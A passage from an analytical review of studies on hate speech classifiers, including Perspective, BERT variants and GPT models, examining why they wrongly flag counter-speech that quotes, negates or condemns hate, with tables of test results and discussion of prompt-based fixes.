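|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | "F*cking hell, what a day" | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Dislike of an object | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 65 | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 65 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 |
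| Abuse of an unprotected group | "Artists are parasites to our society." | 62 | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |
| Neutral mention of a protected group | "I live with two [group]." | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Praise of a protected group | "I love [group]." | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
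| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |

All three classifiers do well on the cauliflower and swearing sentences, which suggests that negative wording alone doesn't trigger flags. Even the Davidson version of BERT does well on them, though it gets most of the other harmless sentences wrong. The training tweets probably explain the near-perfect scores on swearing. Both collections contain thousands of offensive tweets that count as harmless, so a swear word is a poor predictor of the hateful label.

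Perspective's results show most clearly that hostile words and group names trigger flags in combination. Perspective flagged about 5% of the sentences that express dislike of an object and 16% of the neutral sentences about a group. If hostile words and group names each caused flags independently, Perspective would flag about 20% of the sentences that contain both, but it flagged between 82% and 96% of the condemnations and negated sentences. It also flagged 99% of openly hateful sentences like "I hate [group]". A program that looked for a group's name near a hostile word would produce similar results.

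The negated hate test is the strongest evidence against the idea that the writer's emotion causes the flags. Another sentence in this test, "We shouldn't let [group] suffer", expresses concern for the group and no anger at anyone. Yet Perspective left fewer than one in 25 of the test's sentences unflagged. The likely trigger is a word like "suffer" or "die" near the group's name. Such words are negative even in a sympathetic sentence, so a test that only sorts posts by emotional polarity can't separate their effect from that of the writer's emotion.

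Perspective also flagged praise more often than neutral sentences, leaving 54% of the praise unflagged against 84% of the neutral sentences. In 2020, it seems to have been more likely to flag a strong statement about a group than a neutral one, whichever emotion the statement expressed. It later left 95% of the harmless positive posts in GPT-HateCheck unflagged. Google may have improved the service by then, or the longer, machine-written posts may be easier to classify.

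The Davidson version of BERT flagged 79% of the neutral mentions, which contain no hostile words. That is a larger share than it flagged of either kind of condemnation, so the group's name is enough to account for its mistakes on counter-speech. Women are an exception, because this classifier missed a lot of hate against them. For each of the other six groups, it judged 69% to 74% of the template sentences correctly. A program that flagged every one of those sentences would get 77% right, since 325 of the 421 templates are hateful. Perspective did only slightly better than that, at about 80%.

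The classifiers did not flag most negative sentences about things, such as "All cocktails like these are vile," even though these have the same form as hateful sentences about a group. They flagged negative sentences about people more often. Perspective flagged 15% of the sentences that targeted an individual and 37% of those that targeted an unprotected group, and the Davidson version of BERT flagged about two-thirds or more of each. A person who answers a racist with "You make me sick" could therefore be flagged without naming any group.

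Each of the three classifiers did about equally well on condemnation that quotes hate and condemnation that only refers to it, with differences of about three points, so leaving out the exact words of an insult would not have helped the writer much. HateCheck has no control sentences that condemn insults to unprotected groups, such as "Calling dentists disgusting is vile", so it can't show how often the classifiers would flag counter-speech that doesn't mention a protected group.

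### A high score from a program that flags almost nothing

Röttger and colleagues also tested SiftNinja, a moderation service from the company Two Hat, in January 2021. It left about 80% of the sentences in both counter-speech tests unflagged, far more than its rivals, but it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences and none of those like "[group] are disgusting". The 80% result is therefore weak evidence that SiftNinja can recognize counter-speech, since a program that never flagged anything would score 100% on the same tests.

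SiftNinja was more likely to flag a condemnation of hate (20%) than a hateful sentence (9%). It seems to have reacted mainly to slurs. It flagged half of the hateful sentences in the slur test and 82% of the sentences in which people use a reclaimed slur for themselves, but very little else. A classifier's score on counter-speech can be interpreted only alongside its recall, the share of hateful sentences it flags.

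### Training on sentences that fool the classifier

HateCheck finds mistakes but doesn't show whether they come from the training data or the design of the program. The two versions of BERT have the same design, but their results still differ a good deal, which suggests that the data is the cause. Röttger and colleagues suggested adding counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs to the training examples.

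Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, tried something close to this. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 468,928 posts from 11 existing collections. Then 20 trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool it. After each round, the team added the new texts to the training data, retrained the classifier and asked the annotators to fool the new version. Researchers call this adversarial data collection. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

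In the first round the annotators wrote whatever they liked, and the classifier misjudged 65% of their harmless texts and 49% of their hateful ones. (The paper's prose swaps the two figures, but only this order fits its total of 54.7%.) In the second round they received a list of tricks. Three of the twelve tricks for harmless texts were kinds of counter-speech: replies by members of the attacked group, replies by outsiders, and flat denials such as "Jews are not money lovers". Others covered negative remarks about objects, animals, institutions and ideas, such as "this cup is totally rubbish".

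From the second round on, half of the texts were also minimal rewrites that reversed the label of an earlier text. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council", or quote a hateful statement and comment on it. Such pairs make shortcuts less useful because the same insult appears in both a hateful text and a harmless one.

The share of HateCheck sentences that the classifier judged correctly rose from 60% to 95%. For harmless sentences, the share fell to 67% after training on the first round's texts, then reached 93% in the final version. Almost two-thirds of the first-round texts were hateful and none were minimal rewrites, so training on them probably just made the classifier flag more.

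Vidgen and colleagues don't give a separate figure for counter-speech, but we can calculate a minimum. HateCheck has 1,165 harmless sentences, and 314 of them are counter-speech. A classifier that passes 93% of the harmless sentences wrongly flags about 82. Even if all 82 were counter-speech, it would still pass 74% of the counter-speech sentences, compared with about 30% or less for the classifiers in the table.

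That is a large gain, though HateCheck is not a fully independent test of it. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, and the list of tricks resembles HateCheck's tests. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 matching texts when they ignored capitals and punctuation. That is too few to explain the gain, but many other texts may be similar. The final version still misclassified 28% of new texts written to fool it, and 24% of the harmless ones among them. The method is also expensive, since it needs trained and supervised annotators to write hateful texts for weeks.

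### Newer models in English

Later researchers ran HateCheck on language models by simply prompting them to judge each sentence. The figures are again percentages of harmless sentences not flagged, with Perspective included for comparison.

| Model | Year of study | Quotes hate | Refers to hate | Negated hate | Neutral mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2020 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 41 | 60 | 91 | 95 |
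| Llama-3 | 2025 | 6 | 20 | 63 | 92 |
| Mistral | 2025 | 23 | 58 | not given | not given |
| Flan-T5 | 2025 | 15 | 31 | 78 | not given |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2026 | 84 | not given | not given | not given |

The GPT-3.5 scores come from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023). The model flagged nearly all the hateful sentences and none of the sentences about disliked objects. It also didn't flag 91% of the negated sentences, which have a group's name next to a word like "die", so the simple rule that fits Perspective's 2020 results doesn't fit GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 still had trouble with sentences that condemned hate, and more trouble when they quoted the hate in full.

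*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck scores for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Of all the HateCheck tests, all three models had their highest error rate on sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of these sentences but only 8% of neutral mentions of a group. It did worse on quoted hate than Perspective had in 2020, so newer models are not always better at this.

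In September 2026, Wang and Song found much better results with four current models, which scored 95.3% to 96.6% when hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. The only weakness with counter-speech they singled out was MiniMax M3.1 Flash's score of 84%. MiniMax's explanation for one wrong flag was that the text "repeats a derogatory phrase", although the explanation also mentioned the quotation. A higher threshold would remove few of the model's errors, because its reported confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of them.

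The other three models' overall scores imply that even the weakest wrongly flagged fewer than 100 of the 1,165 harmless sentences. At least 24 of those flags were on abuse of unprotected targets, a mistake all four models made. That leaves at most about 73 mistakes on the 314 counter-speech sentences, so each of the three models classified at least three-quarters of them correctly, and probably more. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because HateCheck has been public for years and current models may have seen its sentences and labels during training.

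#### Emotion in emoji

Das and colleagues also used HatemojiCheck, a related set of tests with emoji. One part of it separates emotion from group names unusually well by adding an emoji to sentences like "My new manager is [group]" or replacing the group. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 flagged each version.

| Person described | Angry emoji | No emoji | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a protected group | 85% | 3% | 0% |
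| Cat-lover or similar | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Neither the group nor the anger had much effect alone, but together they usually led to a flag. HatemojiCheck counts the angry version about a protected group as hateful because the writer is annoyed that the manager is, say, a Muslim, so these flags were correct. A flag would be a mistake if the writer were angry on the manager's behalf, but HatemojiCheck doesn't test that here.

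Positive emoji also made GPT-3.5 miss more hate. It caught 99% of sentences like "I find all [group] disgusting", but only 64% when they came with an emoji such as raised hands. This is some of the better evidence that emotional tone affects a classifier's answer, although adding an emoji changes less than rewriting a whole post in a different tone. The sentences were hateful, so the result doesn't directly explain wrong flags on counter-speech.

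### Other languages

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, extended the tests to ten languages with 36,582 new sentences, which native speakers adapted freely from the English ones to sound realistic. The team trained a multilingual model on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it in all ten languages. In every language, it correctly labeled dislike of objects and neutral mentions of groups as non-hateful more often than either kind of condemnation, so the pattern found in English does not depend on English wording.

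The model left 10% of the Arabic condemnations that quote hate unflagged, compared with 23% of the French ones and 61% of the Polish ones. The difference is partly because the model flagged less in Polish overall. It caught 68% of the Polish sentences that express strong negative emotion towards a group, compared with 83% of the Arabic ones. Small differences between languages mean little, since the sentences aren't literal translations.

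Das and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same tests, and in nine of the ten languages it wrongly flagged more of the condemnations that quote hate than the smaller model did. In Arabic it left only 1.4% of them unflagged. GPT-3.5 did catch more hate, but in Arabic and Hindi it also flagged most of the negated sentences, which it handled well in English. The problem was milder in *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate set of Hindi tests, where one classifier left 45% and 43% of the sentences in the two counter-speech tests unflagged.

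*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, on languages of Southeast Asia. It combined new tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with existing ones in Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil. Before any extra training, the models scored lowest on the two counter-speech tests and far better on threats, slurs and hateful swearing. o3 had the best overall results in all eight languages, so a strong average score was again little indication of the problem with counter-speech.

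Ng and colleagues then trained nine of the models further on ordinary hate speech data, mostly from social media. In several languages this raised the scores on counter-speech, but often not even to the 50% expected from random guessing. They think the training data contained too little counter-speech and recommend adding some. Comparing these results with those of Vidgen and colleagues suggests that which examples developers add matters more than how many. However, the two experiments used different models and languages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

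### What isolated sentences leave out

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and each stands alone, while real counter-speech usually replies to someone. "That's a disgusting thing to say about them" is easy to understand below a racist post, but a classifier that receives only the reply can't identify what the writer objects to. HateCheck can't show whether including the whole conversation would help or would make a wrong flag more likely by adding the original post's hateful words.

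Röttger and colleagues also put features such as slurs and swearing into separate tests so that each test would reveal one weakness in a classifier. But a real reply might combine a quoted slur, two swear words and an insult to the person who used the slur. HateCheck, like GPT-HateCheck, has only mild counter-speech and no testimony.

For these reasons, Röttger and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence of a weakness but don't treat a passed test as proof of general ability. Perspective's 16% on condemnation that quotes hate was good evidence that it would flag real people who did the same, while MiniMax's 84% is weaker evidence that it would not flag most of them.

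## Quoting hate in order to condemn it

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrongly classified 9% of expert-written counter-speech as hateful, and Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly flagged 21%. The paper attributes these errors to a failure to distinguish using words from mentioning them. When the researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4 and gave it examples, its wrong flags fell by more than four-fifths, and it still detected almost as much real hate. The evidence that this fix works is stronger than the evidence that confusing use with mention caused the errors, because GPT-4 often mistook a mention for a use and still classified the text as harmless.

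### Use and mention

Two texts in the study contain the words "Jews are born greedy". One consists only of those words and uses them as an insult. The other begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" and mentions the words in order to reject them.

Textbook examples of mention are usually about the words themselves, such as "'Bananas' has seven letters". Gligorić and colleagues also count as mention any words that a writer attributes to someone else, even in paraphrase. This wider definition suits counter-speech, since people who answer an insult rarely repeat it exactly. Checking whether the writer believes the claim can't replace this definition, because a lot of hateful language consists of questions and hints rather than claims.

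Formal writing marks mention with quotation marks or italics, but online replies often leave them out, presumably because readers can see the original post above. In one of the study's pairs, someone complains that schoolchildren are "being forced fed" Islam, and the reply begins "What do you mean by being forced fed?" Gligorić and colleagues cite a comment from earlier research in which the writer says they deleted "the [group] are dumb comment", again without marks around the insult. Even among the expert-written texts in their hate speech test, only seven of 90 contain quotation marks.

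Quotation marks also don't reliably show that a writer is neutral about the words inside them. Robles and Xiong (2025) found in *How quotation marks do mockery in online politicized discourse* that people arguing online use them to mock opponents. Someone who writes that the "refugees" next door have bought a new car is insulting refugees. A program that ignored everything in quotation marks would miss this insult and would be no better at recognizing most counter-speech.

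### The experiment

Gligorić and colleagues drew on existing collections that pair a harmful statement with a reply. For hate speech, they chose replies written by human experts. For misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, the replies came from social media users and recruited participants. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the original and the reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 texts and found that every original used the harmful language and every reply mentioned it.

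The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. The prompt explained both terms and gave counter-narratives as an example of mention. GPT-4 misclassified 20.0% of the counter-speech as use and 4.4% of the hateful texts as mention. The ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 misclassified 6.8% of the counter-speech as use and 20.0% of the hateful texts as mention.

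They then asked the same models whether each text was hateful, and ran several conventional classifiers on the same texts:

| Classifier | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (ToxiGen version) | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 66.7% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 38.9% |
| RoBERTa | 17.8% | 73.3% |
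| GPT-3.5 (instruct version) | 25.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT version) | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 80.0% |

These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 90 counter-speech texts and 90 hateful ones. GPT-4 therefore wrongly flagged eight counter-speech texts (8.9%, with a margin of error of five percentage points), only two fewer than ChatGPT. Its lead over Perspective's identity-attack score, which wrongly flagged 19, is more convincing. HateBERT flagged 22 counter-speech texts and only 20 hateful ones, so its flags did not help distinguish hate from counter-speech in this sample.

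Perspective wrongly flagged the experts' replies about a quarter as often as it flagged HateCheck's condemnations that quote hate. Google may have improved the service since 2020, but the texts also differ. HateCheck's sentences repeat a whole insult, while an expert may quote three or four words and then explain why they are wrong.

Experts also tend to be calm, as the usual definition of counter-speech requires, so the experiment can't show how often the classifiers would flag someone who swears at a racist. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (2025) reports that recent work keeps reusing a few fairly old collections of counter-speech, so other studies probably share this gap.

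### Does missing the mention cause the wrong flag?

If missing the mention were the main cause of wrong flags, models that miss more mentions should flag more counter-speech. GPT-4 missed about three times as many mentions of hate as ChatGPT did, but wrongly flagged slightly fewer texts. The contrast is sharper for misinformation:

| Model | Mentions of misinformation taken for use | Replies wrongly called misinformation |
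|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT version) | 8.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 10.2% |

GPT-4's own answers are also hard to reconcile with a simple chain of errors. It classed 18 of the 90 counter-speech texts as using hateful language but only eight as hateful. So by its answers, at least ten texts used hateful language without being hateful.

Gligorić and colleagues instead looked for the link within each model. They split the counter-speech into texts where the model had missed the mention and texts where it had not, then compared how often it wrongly flagged each group. For hate and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the texts whose mention it had missed and 4.5% of the rest. They conclude that errors in recognising mentions carry over into errors in classifying counter-speech.

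About 800 of the roughly 890 texts in that comparison concerned misinformation. For hate alone, GPT-4's rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The instruct version of GPT-3.5 showed a much clearer gap on hate, 53.1% against 10.3%.

The published percentages also suggest that the researchers didn't divide the texts by each model's own mistakes. For hate, GPT-4's rates fit 4 wrong flags among 32 texts and 4 among 58, and the instruct version's rates fit 17 among 32 and 6 among 58. But GPT-4 had missed only 18 mentions and the instruct version 16, so the group of 32 can't consist of either model's own misses. Perhaps it contains every text that at least one of the three models misjudged.

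If so, classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag texts in which a mention of hate speech is hard to recognise, but this doesn't show that one mistake leads to the other. A harsh phrase in the reply could cause both.

For conventional classifiers, the labels are another possible cause. Gligorić and colleagues note that annotators typically answer questions such as whether a text contains rude, hateful or aggressive language. A reply that quotes an insult contains such language, so a classifier that flags it may have learned the labels correctly.

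### Target groups and quotation marks

Error rates varied considerably with the group the original hate targeted. The last column gives the share of real hate against each group that the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 detected.

| Target of the hate | GPT-4, wrong flags | ChatGPT, wrong flags | ChatGPT, hate detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 12.2% | 14.2% | 98.1% |
| People of colour | 9.1% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
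| Muslims | 4.8% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| LGBT+ people | 2.2% | 6.8% | 80.5% |
| Women | 1.2% | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Disabled people | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| Migrants | 0.8% | 0.4% | 53.6% |

These figures must come from a sample larger than 90, since the printed rate of 12.15% requires at least 107 texts about Jewish people alone. With 13 wrong flags among those 107 texts and one among 85 about women, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The rate for people of colour could come from a single mistake in 11 texts. Together, the percentages fit about 950 texts and an overall error rate for GPT-4 of about 3.5%, well below the 8.9% in the smaller test. The 8.9% headline figure may therefore overstate how often GPT-4 made this mistake on expert replies.

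GPT-4 passed 88% of the replies about Jewish people, most of which presumably name them, so Gligorić and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models treat the mere mention of some groups as impermissible. A more modest explanation is that ChatGPT seems to have been more likely to flag any text about Jewish people, hateful or not, than text about migrants, since it flagged nearly all the hate against Jewish people and only about half the hate against migrants. Text about disabled people is an exception, with a high detection rate and few wrong flags.

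The content of the replies could also explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues changed only the group's name in their templates, whereas these replies answer different accusations. If the collections contain cruder hate against Jewish people than against women, the replies defending Jewish people will repeat cruder words. Some effect of the name itself is still plausible, because *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that names such as "jews" and "gay" contributed strongly to wrong flags by commercial moderation services.

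GPT-4 wrongly flagged two of the seven counter-speech texts with quotation marks (28.6%) and six of the 83 without them (7.2%). These samples are small, and by Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. The misinformation replies provide somewhat better evidence, since GPT-4 wrongly flagged five of the 20 with quotation marks and about 10% of the others.

Even if the gap is real, the quotation marks may not cause it. Gligorić and colleagues expected the gap because people who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language and use the marks to distance themselves from it. To separate the effect of the marks from that of the language, a tester would have to give a model the same reply with and without them. If the severity of the language is the cause, removing the marks wouldn't help the writer avoid being flagged.

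### Strongly worded disagreement

A comparison by Gligorić and colleagues seems to count against the idea that negative tone causes wrong flags. For each model, they compared the words in misinformation replies it had wrongly flagged with those in replies it had judged correctly. They report that the wrongly flagged replies contained more words like "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", while the correctly judged ones contained more words like "fake", "lies" and "misleading". They infer that models make fewer mistakes when a writer disagrees strongly.

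However, the preprint's formulas define the two sets the other way round. If the formulas are right, "fake" and "lies" are typical of the replies that the models wrongly flagged, and strong wording was associated with more errors.

The notation supports the prose, because the set with the strong words is marked with a tick and the other set with a cross. The words themselves arguably support the formulas. The list with "vaccine" also includes "please", "correct", "safe" and "CDC", which sound like polite corrections that GPT-4 should have little trouble with. The list with "fake" includes "news", "always", "everything" and "country". Someone who writes that the news always lies could easily look like a source of misinformation to a model that sees only the reply. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the result is not good evidence for either side.

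*Angry but Accurate*, a study of 264,737 tweets about COVID-19, found that posts opposing false claims were more emotionally negative than posts supporting them. A model that used negative emotion as a shortcut on this subject would learn to associate it with people correcting misinformation. But the study is weak evidence about hate speech, and in GPT-HateCheck negative emotion is associated with hateful posts instead. A classifier could therefore still flag an angry reply to a racist, even if the same tone would help someone arguing about vaccines.

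### Teaching the distinction in a prompt

The original prompt defined hateful content as text that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on characteristics like race and religion. It contained nothing about quotation or counter-speech. Gligorić and colleagues improved it in three steps:

1. They defined use and mention, and added a rule that text which quotes, refers to or paraphrases hate to provide a counter-narrative is not hateful.
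2. They gave five short examples with answers. Three use hateful language, such as "gay people are a burden to our society". The other two condemn such statements, one of them by calling that claim "incredibly ignorant".
3. They asked the model to reason before answering. It first had to decide whether the text used or mentioned hateful language, and only then whether the text was hateful.

The model should classify "Calling Muslims disgusting is vile and I'm sick of it" as "not hateful" by first detecting the insult and then detecting that the writer mentions it to condemn it.

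The researchers tested the instructions and the examples separately before combining them with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's results for hate speech were:

| Prompt | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| With instructions only | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| With examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| With definitions, rule, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

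(The two figures of 79.8% are probably misprints for 78.8%, which is what the reported relative change of 1.49% gives.)

The reported reductions are consistent with wrong flags falling from 23 to four, so this test too must have used more than 90 replies. The number of hateful texts detected seems to have fallen from 67 to 65, which could be chance. On the invented site with 300 counter-speech posts and 100 hateful ones, the full prompt would wrongly flag about 22 fewer counter-speech posts and miss two or three more hateful ones. Few operators would object to that, but the experiment doesn't show how the prompt affects other harmless posts.

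The full prompt, as printed in the preprint, ends with "not hateful" already filled in for the text that GPT-4 has to judge. This must be a copying error, because GPT-4 is unlikely to have detected 78% of the hate if it had been given that answer every time.

The prompt also worked on hate speech with the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5, where wrong flags fell by 78% and the amount of hate detected fell by 4%. On misinformation, ChatGPT's wrong flags fell by 73%, but it also missed 27% of the misinformation it had previously detected, while GPT-4 missed less than 3% of what it had detected. A weaker model may apply the exemption too freely, so an operator should measure both kinds of error before adopting the prompt.

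The rule and the examples also specified how to label counter-speech, which the original prompt had left open, so the improvement doesn't prove that GPT-4 had been unable to make the distinction. It may have correctly identified some of the quotations all along and flagged them under a stricter standard for repeating hate. The difference hardly matters to someone running a site, since the same instructions fix both problems. Gligorić and colleagues recommend that developers state explicitly how a classifier should treat mentioned language.

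### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Wang and Song's HateCheck results suggest that current models would do better, but HateCheck is an easier and more artificial test. The expert replies, like HateCheck's sentences, have been public for years, so new models may have been trained on them.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from real posts. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets that represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful. The researchers then examined the non-hateful tweets that conventional classifiers had scored as most hateful. Most used profane or aggressive language without targeting a protected group, but others quoted or mentioned hate. So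 on an ordinary day, classifiers mistake offensive language for hate more often than they mistake a mention of hate for an expression of it, though counter-speech is probably also much rarer than swearing.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without giving it examples. It detected much of the hate, but with very low precision. They didn't analyse its mistakes in the same way, so it is unclear how many involved quotation.

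Even with better instructions, newer models may still wrongly flag some quoted hate speech. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models written criteria and found that they sometimes relied on "broad safety heuristics" instead. For example, some models blocked requests that only mentioned harmful procedures, although the criterion didn't call for this. Such a model might also flag a quoted slur despite a rule that exempts it.

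### Hate disguised as quotation

Hateful people could exploit an exemption for mentioned hate. Someone could post "People round here say Muslims are disgusting. I'm only repeating what I hear" and spread the insult while disowning it. Gligorić and colleagues accept that their remedy might let through harmful content framed as counter-speech, and that people can use mentioned language to hide what they mean. They add that people can use counter-speech to harass those they disagree with, and that people dispute whether mentioning certain slurs is acceptable. They call for further testing before platforms adopt specific guidelines.

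Their experiment couldn't have detected the problem because, in the sample that the annotators checked, all the hateful texts used hateful language and all the harmless ones mentioned it. A model that labeled every mention harmless, whatever the writer's purpose, would have scored perfectly on this sample. The small drop in detected hate therefore shows that the prompt rarely causes the model to miss open hate, but it doesn't show how the model handles disguised hate.

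The rule offers some protection because it exempts mentioned hate "when debunking". The man who is only repeating what he hears debunks nothing, so a model that followed the rule closely could still flag him. But the bus passenger who reports the insult to Muslims and how sick it made her feel debunks nothing either. Requiring an argument or a condemnation may fail people who give testimony, while exempting every report of hate lets people disguise hate as a report.

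In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) encountered this difficulty when they built a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They wrote 72 pairs of sentences with the same slur in both, one labelled misogynistic and the other harmless. The best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of the pairs. A large language model labelled every sentence correctly, but it had already been exposed to the test's design.

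In Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example, the sentence labeled harmless states that calling a woman the slur is wrong, and the one labeled misogynistic reports that someone called her the slur. They treat the report as a use of the slur, but it is a mention by Gligorić and colleagues' definition, and a friend of the woman might well write it. The language model gave the same label but marked two sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag a witness who reports an insult without adding that it was wrong.

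## Classifiers that are given information about emotion

Several research teams have taught hate speech classifiers to recognise emotion to try to improve their accuracy. The gains were small, usually about two points out of 100 or less, and in one experiment average accuracy fell. None of the teams measured how often their classifiers flag angry or sad counter-speech as hate. Still, their data helps to explain why Jin and colleagues found more mistakes on harmless negative posts, because "negative" covers emotions with different links to hate. In *HS-EMO* (2023), Schäfer and Kistner added emotion labels to 1,000 tweets that other researchers had already labelled for hate. A third of the disgusted tweets were hateful, compared with 19% of the angry ones and 15% of the sad ones, which is about the same as in the whole collection.

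### Negative words in hateful and ordinary posts

Hateful posts tend to be negative. In *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018) collected posts by jihadists, German far-right extremists, incels (men who blame women for their own lack of sexual partners) and others, and scored them with dictionaries that give words a value, such as +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "bad". The jihadist tweets were more negative than random tweets, and the German far-right tweets were more negative still. About 65% of the misogynistic incel posts and 75% of the racist Dutch posts were negative.

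A classifier trained on these posts and on random tweets would correctly learn that negative words predict hate. But random tweets poorly represent the posts it would have to distinguish from hate on a real site, where people also argue about politics and complain about racism. The same team hand-labelled 7,500 tweets from political debates in the US, the UK and Canada, and found that 45% were negative and only 10% were positive.

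Suppose that 75% of hateful posts are negative, as in the Dutch data, and that 45% of all other posts are negative, as in the political tweets. The invented site, with 100 hateful posts among 10,000, would then have 75 negative posts that are hateful and 4,455 that are not, so only about one negative post in 60 would be hateful. Although hateful posts are more negative on average, a post's negativity is weak evidence that it is hateful. It is even weaker evidence for counter-speech, which is probably more negative than the average political tweet.

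The dictionaries did worst on tweets about Orania, a community in South Africa that seeks to preserve Afrikaner culture. Many of them give "apartheid" a negative score, so they rated a neutral sentence about Orania's founding after apartheid as negative. The same would happen to most accounts of discrimination, since it is hard to describe an injustice without naming it. De Smedt and colleagues also noticed that tweets defending Orania were less often negative than tweets attacking it. Some of the attacks were hateful, such as a call to burn the place down, but the dictionaries would also rate a calm objection to racial segregation as negative.

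### Which negative emotions go with hate

Schäfer and Kistner took their tweets from a collection made during the Covid-19 pandemic, much of it about India. The people who compiled it had already labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive, profane or none of these. One annotator then chose the emotion each writer presumably felt. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Emotion | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful, offensive or profane |
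|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 172 | 34% | 81% |
| Anger | 352 | 19% | 79% |
| Fear | 79 | 16% | 38% |
| Sadness | 158 | 15% | 30% |
| Surprise | 62 | 11% | 65% |
| Joy | 113 | 2% | 69% |
| All, including unclear or no emotion | 1,000 | 18% | 65% |

Schäfer and Kistner mainly discuss the combined category in the last column, which covers hateful, offensive and profane tweets. Anger and disgust account for 64% of the tweets in this category, while sadness accounts for 7% of them and 32% of the harmless tweets. Knowing only whether a tweet's emotion is positive or negative doesn't help predict this category. Of the 761 tweets with one of the four negative emotions, 65% were in the category, the same as the overall rate. The rate was slightly higher for joyful tweets because so many of them contained swearing.

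Polarity is better at predicting hate alone, since 21% of the negative tweets were hateful and almost none of the joyful ones were. But most of that difference comes from how rarely joyful tweets were hateful. Among the negative emotions, only disgust made a tweet much more likely than average to be hateful. Anger is strongly linked to bad language and hardly at all to hate. The annotator counted contempt as a kind of disgust, so this fits the psychological distinction Marques draws on, in which an angry person wants someone to behave differently and a contemptuous person wants to exclude them.

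I would be more confident in these figures if a second person had labelled the emotions.

Because there was only one annotator, agreement can't be measured. That annotator may have inferred disgust from the insults themselves, which would make the link between disgust and hate partly circular. The hate labels are also broad enough to include tweets that don't abuse a protected group. One of the two joyful tweets labelled hateful supports a campaign for India's prime minister to resign, and another tweet labelled hateful calls the ruling party's online staff "gutter worms".

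The low figure for sadness also doesn't show that classifiers treat sad testimony fairly. In the published examples, the sad and harmless tweets are mostly about the pandemic, such as one about colleagues whose relatives were dying. Someone sad about a racist insult will often name a group and repeat the insult.

### Training one model on hate and emotion

In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks at once. A shared part turns each post into a list of numbers, and separate smaller parts use those numbers to answer questions such as whether the post is hateful and which emotion it expresses. Training adjusts the shared part to reduce mistakes on both questions. Developers hope it will learn to represent emotion in a way that also helps detect hate speech.

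Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, were the first to train a model on emotion and abuse detection together. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 74.4 to 76.0 out of 100 on a set of offensive tweets, and from 78.3 to 79.6 on tweets labelled for racism and sexism. These gains came from a version that kept a separate component for abuse and gave the shared component a weight of only 0.1. When the two tasks shared a single component, F1 barely changed on the offensive tweets and fell slightly on the tweets labelled for racism and sexism.

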